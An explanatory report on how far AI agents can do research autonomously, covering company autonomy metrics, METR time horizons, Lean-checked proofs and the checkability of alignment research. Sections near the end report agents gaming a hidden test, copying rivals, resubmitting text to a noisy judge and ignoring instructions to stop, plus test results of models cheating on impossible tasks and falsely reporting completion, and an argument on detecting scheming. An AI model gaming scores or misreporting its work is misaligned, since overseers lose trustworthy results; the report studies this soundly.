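The version without human decisions is also a limited test of autonomy. It followed a fixed sequence of stages and finished in 20 to 25 minutes, while Wen and colleagues' agents could spend days testing and revising their ideas. A stronger model with more freedom to check its own work might make fewer mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested only one model and acknowledge that other models would fail in different ways.

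### Agents that needed babysitting

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) gave agents a practical problem from the telecoms company Nokia. Engineers who report a network fault want to find earlier documents about the same problem among hundreds of thousands of records. The agents had to build a search system that ranked a relevant document first as often as possible.

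The best of eight attempts by agents succeeded on 34.3% of queries. A comparable system built by people succeeded on 20.0%, and a combination of several such systems on 25.1%. Nokia's best internal system did better than the agents, at 38.0%. Min and colleagues' project took ten weeks, compared with about ten months for the human-built systems. An attempt with the most successful agent cost an estimated $150 to $200 in fees.

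The agents were good at adjusting settings but poor at changing their approach. The internal system used a second model to reorder the search results, extra training examples written by AI, and a combination of several models. No agent tried any of these, even when its instructions described them. Running more experiments didn't make up for this. One team of agents ran 132 experiments and reached only 26.5%, while the best attempt took 17.

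Min and colleagues write that the agents needed human "babysitting". They went idle, stopped early despite instructions to continue, left computing power unused and repeated experiments they had already done. One model sometimes tried to repair the surrounding software instead of doing the research. The researchers fixed the early stopping with a short script that restarted the agent whenever it finished, which suggests that some of this babysitting is part of setting up the surrounding software and needn't be repeated for every project.

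The harness may also partly explain the agents' lack of imagination. The researchers gave single agents a list of options for preparing the data, to make them look beyond the usual settings. The agents then mostly switched between these options and seldom wrote anything new. Wen and colleagues had found a similar problem when they prescribed the steps.

Min and colleagues caution that their study was not a controlled comparison. The agents started with data, code, tests and earlier systems that people had made, so the ten weeks don't include all the work behind the result. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and an older open model from OpenAI, and newer agents might need less help. The study shows what went wrong with these agents on one problem, but is weaker evidence about whether agents in general can do open-ended research.

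### What people still had to do

People didn't have to direct every step of these experiments, but they still made many of the decisions that determined whether the results were useful.

| Experiment | Choosing the problem | Building the test | Starting and stopping | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | Picked a problem with one clear score | Made three datasets and removed patterns that gave away the answers | Launched and monitored runs from a dashboard | Disqualified cheating and tried the methods on new data |
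| Ten failures | Chose the behaviours and the models | Read about 25 examples and 25 model replies for each benchmark | Set a limit of 48 hours, or less if progress stopped | Chose further tests and compared the results |
| Social science | Chose the datasets and approved each question | Wrote the marking criteria | Could stop a paper at three points | Decided whether to publish |
| Telecom | Chose the task and the range of options | Supplied the data and the measure of success | Restarted stalled agents and ended the runs | Compared the system with existing ones |

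None of the four studies reports how many hours this took, so they can't show how much human time the agents saved. Zhu and colleagues say they didn't measure the time people spent on their decisions. Min and colleagues compare weeks with months of calendar time rather than hours of work.

Reusing a test reduces the human time needed per result, but most of the about 150 methods for each alignment failure were useful only as steps towards the best one. It is fairer to compare the time spent preparing the benchmarks with the time people would have needed to find an equally good method themselves.

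Human decisions during each run don't get faster with repetition. If each of the three decisions about a social-science paper took ten minutes, a person would spend half an hour on a paper the system produced in less than 25 minutes. One researcher could then barely keep up with a single copy of the system, although writing the same paper by hand might have taken weeks.

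## Has giving agents autonomy sped up research inside AI companies?

Agents now do much of the routine work of AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and an outside assessment found that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before. It is much less clear how much of this speedup comes from letting agents work unsupervised, because the companies have mostly measured other things.

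Some of AI companies' figures measure activity, such as how long agents run or how many experiments people launch. Others measure human effort saved, and a few measure progress, meaning how quickly the company's models improve. One of these can increase without the others. An agent that runs all night on an unnecessary experiment adds activity without saving anyone's time, and saving time on experiments does little for progress if the main delay is somewhere else.

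### More agents, running for longer

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures running time rather than output. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken idea adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in that time.

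OpenAI published a second report in November. The table combines its figures with those from the September report. The November figures come from EconoTimes and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The dollar amounts show the value of the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

| | September report (mid-August) | November report (October) |
|---|---|---|
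| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Daily use by the median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use by a researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

Each researcher's 5.7 agent-workdays are equivalent to nearly two agents running day and night. The dollar value of the median researcher's use quadrupled, while running time less than doubled. OpenAI cautions that switching to more expensive models, or changes in how models and harnesses behave, can raise the dollar figures, so they are a poor measure of how much more work agents are doing.

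The number of experiments per person running them also reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. This is another measure of activity, since it counts pointless experiments as well as useful ones. OpenAI also had much more computing power by August, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

The evidence of saved effort is better in OpenAI's technical support. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. People are clearly doing less of this work, though OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this has saved. Autonomy may explain little of the saving, since an agent can diagnose a failed experiment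 while its user watches.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output text by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the text. That share probably understates how much agents influence plans, because a decision that shapes months of work can take one paragraph, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

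### Success without human help

OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish a task unaided are a better measure of autonomy. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates depend on how OpenAI decides what counts as a success. In the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Suppose 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents succeed at 46 of them, while another 50 have an unclear outcome and agents succeed at 10 of those. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate would be 37% (56/150). OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison between March and October, so readers can't directly combine those figures with the success rates in the September report.

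The success rate could also rise because people change what they delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and monitoring went from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. This is a realistic concern because monitoring did grow during the year, according to OpenAI's own data.

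OpenAI says researchers also increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of that effect. Changes in what researchers delegated would have to be very large to double the success rate by themselves, so agents almost certainly did improve, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

The unaided rate also leaves out work in which agents saved people time but needed some help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If a six-hour task takes half an hour to specify and an hour to check, an agent that succeeds by itself gives a leverage of 4. One that needs a single 15-minute correction still gives 3.4, though the unaided rate doesn't count it as a success.

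An agent can complete a task successfully and still contribute little to research. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September, had come from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

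### Interventions and who leads the work

Anthropic reported that the average number of human interventions in its employees' Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled.

This suggests that people were saving effort, but the two results may not cover the same work, because the intervention count is an average over sessions in general and the success rate is only for the hardest category. Claude itself judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they had succeeded. Fewer interventions may not mean less human time, because 3.3 interventions of ten minutes each take longer than 5.4 of five minutes. Anthropic also released stronger models during this period, which would reduce the need for corrections even if people supervised agents as closely as before.

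As Claude Code users in general gain experience, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Among businesses that build their own products on Claude, Anthropic found a similar shift away from approving each step. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks, and because experienced users may bring more of the complex ones. These figures show how much autonomy people allow, but not whether the work got done faster.

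Anthropic later measured how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, which makes it much more informative than a count of prompts or lines of code. But it relies partly on Claude's own ratings and leaves out the time people spend supervising.

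In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expects human review to become the bottleneck. OpenAI's running times show how this could happen. If the output of one agent-workday took 20 minutes to review, a researcher would need almost two hours a day to review 5.7 agent-workdays. If the agents then ran five times as much, the researcher would need nine and a half hours. Beyond that point, more running time would not add progress unless people reviewed less of the work or reviewed it faster.

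### How long a task can agents handle?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests what agents can do without help on a standard set of tasks. It records how long the tasks take people, then has models attempt them. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time, though the agent may finish them much faster. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, far longer than almost any turn in Claude Code at the time.

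*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The speed of this improvement seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis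 couldn't rule out.

OpenAI's success rates make it possible to estimate a similar horizon for its internal research. A standard curve for how success falls with task length is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the rate is one half. The October rates of 46% and 35% fit this curve if b is about 0.66 and h is about 2.2 hours, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks. That horizon is less than a tenth of the 27 hours METR found. The same curve gives an 80% success rate only for tasks of about 16 minutes.

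Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam matches the benchmark estimate to the models in use.

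The gap is a good reason not to convert time horizons directly into faster research, but it doesn't show that the benchmark results are wrong. Time horizons measure capability under good conditions, on tasks with complete instructions and a known solution, whereas a researcher's request may be vague, depend on something a colleague said last week or turn out to be impossible. OpenAI's unaided rate also excludes tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in.

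METR's newer tests include work that depends more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Long time horizons on software tasks therefore don't mean that agents can choose the right research question or recognise a poor answer to it.

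### Experiments on people using AI

METR has also tested AI's effect on working speed. Its first result came from a randomised trial in 2025, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

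That trial is now mostly of historical interest. The developers used early-2025 tools on large projects whose code they already understood, where they had unusually little to gain from AI. In newer data that METR (2026) reported in February, developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, although both results were consistent with no effect. Many developers now held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the effect hard to measure and probably made AI look less useful than it was.

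Surveys still need to be treated with caution, because what developers felt differed from what METR measured. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The same caution applies to OpenAI's survey about how much headcount researchers would trade for agents, since none of the 101 respondents had to give up any colleagues.

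METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, then gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

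This is unusually good evidence of human effort saved, since METR counted only the time people were actively working and gave everyone the same task. It shows that replacing the model can save a lot of time without changing company policy or the amount of training compute. Some of the saving may still come from autonomy, because an agent that people can leave alone for longer takes up less of their active time. The pilot tested only one task with an easily measured result, so the speed-up could be much smaller in research with no clear score.

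### Are the companies' models improving faster?

The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic also gave the team results from unreleased models, which matters because public models alone may not reflect recent progress.

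Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate, which is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks were analysed. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make their later improvement look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were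 near 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Taking 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9 estimate gives about the same result (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

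This was more than some informed observers had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own figure was closer. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than double. In a confidential edition of the same report, it gave a central estimate slightly under two and accepted that the real figure might be higher.

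Outsiders can't check METR's most important judgements. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore an informed guess by people who saw confidential data, and the public benchmark trend doesn't establish it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, so the assessment can't show which kind of research gained most.

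Even with faster progress at Anthropic, METR found that agents could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Newer models may be improving more slowly at work that benchmarks don't measure.

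### How much credit belongs to autonomy?

If METR is right, AI assistance probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Progress still required more compute, but growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The published figures for OpenAI don't separate the effect of agents on the number of experiments from the effect of extra chips.

It is harder to divide AI's contribution between better models and greater autonomy, because each makes the other more useful. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task, a supervised agent gets six check-ins and succeeds 80% of the time. The table assumes that checking a finished result takes half an hour and that the supervised rate stayed the same all year. It uses OpenAI's unaided success rates for March and October to compare the human hours per good result.

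| | Supervised | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| March agent (13% unaided) | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| October agent (35% unaided) | 3.0 | 1.9 |

In this example, letting the March agent work alone would have taken up more of people's time, and replacing it with the October agent under the same supervision would have saved none. Doing both saves 1.1 hours, so attributing the whole saving to either the model or the autonomy would make little sense. In reality, a better model would probably also do better under supervision, so some of the gain would come without more autonomy.

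Anthropic's figure for the share of work Claude leads gives a rough idea of how much autonomy could contribute. If Claude led 26% of the work and that work took no human time, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about 1.35 times. If the work instead took a tenth of the human time it otherwise would, the speed-up would be 1.31 times. These figures are for human labour, and limited compute would make the effect on progress smaller. For delegation alone to make progress 1.7 times as fast, Claude would have to lead at least 41% of the work, and considerably more if compute was also a constraint.

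Much of the gain probably came from AI helping with work that people still led. In METR's comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, people stayed involved throughout, and the better model still saved them nearly half their active time. However, Claude's share had been growing quickly and was probably higher by October, and agents may also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

A company could measure the effect of autonomy more directly by giving researchers the same model and similar tasks, then randomly assigning them to approve each step, monitor the agent or leave it alone. It would need to count all human hours, including time spent checking and repairing results, and see which results still held up a few months later. OpenAI and Anthropic have the agents and records to run such an experiment, but neither has published one.

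## Which research results can be checked well enough to delegate the work?

Delegating research saves work only if people can tell an agent's good results from its bad ones. The earlier formula for human hours assumed they always can. In practice, some wrong results pass the check, and the number depends on both the agent and the check.

### How many accepted results are wrong

Let q be the agent's success rate and b the chance that a wrong result passes, and assume that good results always pass. Out of all attempts, a share q is good and passes, and a share (1 − q)·b is wrong and passes anyway. Therefore

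share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − q)·b / (q + (1 − q)·b)

| Agent's success rate | Check misses 10% of wrong results | Check misses 40% of wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 9% |
| 35% | 16% | 43% |
| 1% | 91% | 98% |

A check that works well when an agent is usually right can be useless on problems the agent rarely solves. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, most accepted results are wrong even if the check catches nine errors in ten. To bring the share of accepted results that are wrong down to 1%, the check could miss only about one error in 10,000.

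A poor check also makes delegation look more productive than it is. In the earlier example, an unsupervised agent with a 35% success rate and a six-minute check gave a researcher about ten good results a day, provided the check missed nothing. If the check misses 40% of wrong results, the researcher accepts 12 results a day, because fewer attempts seem to fail, but only seven of them are good.

Suppose an hour's reading would miss only 10% of wrong results. The researcher would accept fewer than three results a day, including a wrong one about every two days. The six-minute check gives between four and five more good results a day than the hour's reading, and about as many more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong result is smaller than the benefit from a good one. That may be true of ideas for speeding up a program, which someone will soon try out, but not of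 a test that decides whether a model is safe to release.

A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers miss different errors. If each independently misses 40% of wrong results, both miss 16%, and the share of accepted results that are wrong falls from 43% to 23%. If they miss the same errors, the share stays at 43%.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to having a check that catches every error. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking so many steps by hand is impractical, so mathematicians write the proof in a language such as Lean and have a computer check it.

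In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs came with a Lean version.

One of the released proofs was of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that a problem in which many constraints must hold at once can be extremely hard to solve, even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, couldn't read the paper without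 help from an AI. People could still be confident in the theorem because there was a Lean version of the proof.

In November, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns many-dimensional shapes with flat faces. On an ordinary cube, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the disproof without looking at it because it had a Lean certificate, meaning a computer could check the proof.

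Proofs checked in Lean are about as favourable to autonomy as research gets. The time a reader needs to check an ordinary proof rises with the length and strangeness of the argument, but a reader who relies on Lean can skip the argument. Both v and b in the formulas are then close to zero, so an agent can fail ninety-nine times out of a hundred and waste only computing power.

About 45% of the papers in the same release came with Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. Three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Three is a small number out of roughly 400, but it reflects only the errors found in the first five weeks, and finding more means reading papers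 like the one Moshkovitz could not get through.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one they wanted. Suppose an agent has to prove that every shape of a certain kind has a short path between any two corners, but the definition of that kind accidentally excludes all shapes. The statement is then true because there are no shapes that could be counterexamples, and the agent can prove it in one line.

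*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, calls such mistakes misformalizations and sorts them by where they arise. Some come from translating a clear statement into Lean incorrectly, and others from an accurate statement that leaves out details Lean needs. The rest arise because the original text doesn't match what its author meant, and these are the hardest for a Lean expert from another field to fix. Several attempts to formalize one of Paul Erdős's problems, number 978, ended with people refining the problem itself.

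A reviewer also has to check the code for gaps in the proof, which Lean allows an author to leave by writing "sorry", and for new assumptions added as axioms. Lean itself has had a bug of the kind that can make it accept a false statement. Xena Project recommends several tests for Lean code written by AI, and in mid-November nobody had yet done them systematically for OpenAI's papers. Checking the code is much less work than reading the proofs, and people can share or automate most of it.

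A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI told to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the code, even if the AI changed the argument to get there. They found that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, about equations for fluid flow, does not follow the written one. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a more benign case. ChatGPT drafted a proof, and a second AI system, Aristotle, translated it into Lean. The human mathematicians later noticed a gap in the draft, which confused them because the formal proof was already complete. They had to translate the formal proof back into ordinary language to find out that Aristotle had repaired the argument.

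If the formal statement is right, neither case casts doubt on the theorem. But both matter to readers who want to use the paper's method elsewhere, because the method as written may not work.

A proof checker also can't establish whether a result is important, so experts have to judge that themselves. Huiberts considers the practical relevance of the Hirsch disproof limited. An AI told her that the smallest shape the disproof constructs has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and the software used in practice relies on many tricks that the conjecture ignores. But the result rules out a fast version of one famous method in its traditional form, and Kalai was especially happy to see it.

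Some mathematicians object to the whole approach. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe OpenAI's release as industrial pollution. They argue that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it, and that large numbers of unreadable papers use up the limited human attention this needs. The argument gives little reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked, though it is much stronger as a point about understanding. Anyone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds can rely on Lean, but a researcher who wants to build on the ideas must spend just as long studying them, however easy the proof was to produce.

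### Tests, experiments and scores

Most research has no proof checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks fields by the strength of their checks. Fields with formal proofs come first, followed by those with tests that a computer can run and those with physical measurements. Fields that rely on human judgement or the opinion of another AI model are near the bottom. For example, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work in the chemistry system ChemCrow.

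They also found that, of 24 research systems, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a particular run, and only 38% report any method for checking that a result is new. As a result, a reader can often run an agent's code but can't tell whether the reported result was typical or the best of many attempts. Developers could fix much of this with little effort, because an agent's software can save a full record of every run.

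How far someone can check alignment research depends on the type of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026, Forethought) divides it as follows.

| Type | What an agent would do | How people could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Design and run experiments towards a given aim | Measurements, once someone has chosen what to measure |
| Conceptual research | Work out what to aim for and how to measure it | Mostly by thinking about it |
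| Direct work | Make a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data | The behaviour of that system, as far as tests reveal it |

Designing benchmarks counts as conceptual work here, although the people who run the experiments often do it too. People had to choose the benchmarks for Anthropic's agents, so the agents automated most of the empirical work but little of the conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate empirical research anyway, since it needs almost the same abilities as capabilities research. That makes it more urgent to decide which numbers the agents should improve.

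The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew similar lines in a 2025 essay. The easiest work to evaluate is what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up", where the only question is whether a score improved. Normal science comes next, where people judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. Conceptual research is the hardest, because experiments and formal methods settle little. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about delegating the first two, since researchers in physics, biology and mathematics have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Carlsmith sees a much weaker record of agreement in philosophy and in predictions about the future.

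But a score is useful only to the extent that it measures what the researcher wants. In 2026, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact examined this using the records of its own automated alignment research. In each run, four to six Claude agents shared a task and submitted a couple of hundred findings over about 16 hours. A program scored every submission on a test the agents couldn't see and published the scores on a leaderboard.

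The first task was to teach a model a set of invented concepts without making it incoherent. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. According to the records, however, one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, and another had skipped the practice test and tuned its method directly to the hidden one. A third decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping for a lucky score. The researcher hadn't noticed any of this, though it didn't ruin the run.

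In the second case, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that further training wouldn't remove it. The test was accidentally so easy that they reached the top score almost immediately. They then devised harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. When the team repeated the run, the agents did much the same thing. Arcadia considers this its most successful task by far, and suggests that the agents were free to pursue the task's actual purpose because they had no score to chase. The work was still difficult to check because the agents' descriptions of it became harder to understand as the run went on.

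The last task had no clear measure of success. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After around 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text until it got a high score. When the researchers told them to go back to doing good science, the agents mostly kept following the original instruction to raise the score.

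A second run of the blog-post task also seemed worthless to the researcher, but some of the agents had done real work, such as gathering and analysing posts from a forum. People had therefore missed useful work in this run, as well as cheating in another run that looked good. There were only three tasks, and the last one fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged the agents to treat the exercise as a game. Still, the result on the second task is evidence against the rule that the best work to delegate is whatever has a score.

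### Judging the work and judging the worker

Arcadia found the cheating mainly by copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy what it was trying to do. Carlsmith would call this process-focused evaluation. Output-focused evaluation means examining the result itself, as a physicist does when checking a string theory textbook for accuracy. A reader who can't follow string theory can instead consider the authors' reputation and how the publisher reviewed the book.

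People usually decide whether to trust a result by both examining it and considering who produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's review may be good enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has hidden on purpose, so the manager also needs to consider whether the employee is likely to hide any.

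Agents' research is harder to accept than a colleague's, even when the papers look equally good, because a researcher generally has reason to think that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. Evidence that an agent is trying to do so has to come from its record on tasks that people can check, from its internal activity or from asking it. Arcadia's method of asking the agent is convenient, but an agent can give a false answer, and the researchers don't rely on it too heavily. The log of what the agent did is better evidence.

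### Safety assessments

Research used to decide whether a powerful AI system is safe may be the hardest to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute make this case by considering a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors.

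Their argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming and don't sabotage it. It has five steps:

1. A safety assessment depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement errs systematically.
2. Agents trained on that judgement will make errors that people don't notice.
3. These errors will probably be harder to find than those in human research.
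4. Even if every paper is sound, their errors and assumptions may be linked, so combining them as if they were independent gives too much confidence.
5. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Here a company might deploy a dangerous system first.

Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm and seeing what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much they can infer about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this problem from tasks that are hard to define but easy to judge, such as recognising a picture of a bus.

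The second and third steps depend partly on how companies train agents. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes the errors they can see and leaves the others. Suppose an agent succeeds 35% of the time and makes two kinds of error equally often. Reviewers miss 10% of the first kind and 80% of the second. Training then eliminates the first kind, so those attempts now succeed.

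| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 67.5% |
| Share of results that reviewers reject | 36% | 6.5% |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 46% | 28% |

The agent has improved, but more than a quarter of the results that reviewers accept are wrong. Because reviewers now reject only one result in fifteen, they might reasonably but wrongly conclude that they can read less carefully.

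Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could infer from the name what the test is for. Agents produce more research than people, so reviewers have less time for each piece. More advanced agents could rely on arguments that no human can follow. If agents start to design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that uses it.

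A numerical example illustrates the fourth step. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rest on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent would pass every test as easily as an honest one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%, but a single good test of the theory could change it a lot.

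This problem matters particularly for delegation because agents can produce those extra papers very cheaply. Copies of one model share their weights, training data and habits, so a hundred copies checking each other may catch few errors that one would miss. Human reviewers also share biases.

The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. Agents therefore sometimes try to look successful when they aren't, but the testers caught these cases, so the figures don't show that the resulting errors escape notice. The claim about linked evidence is better supported, since it follows from the arithmetic whenever papers share an assumption that could be wrong. It is still unknown how often this happens and how badly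 people misjudge it.

### Human research has errors too

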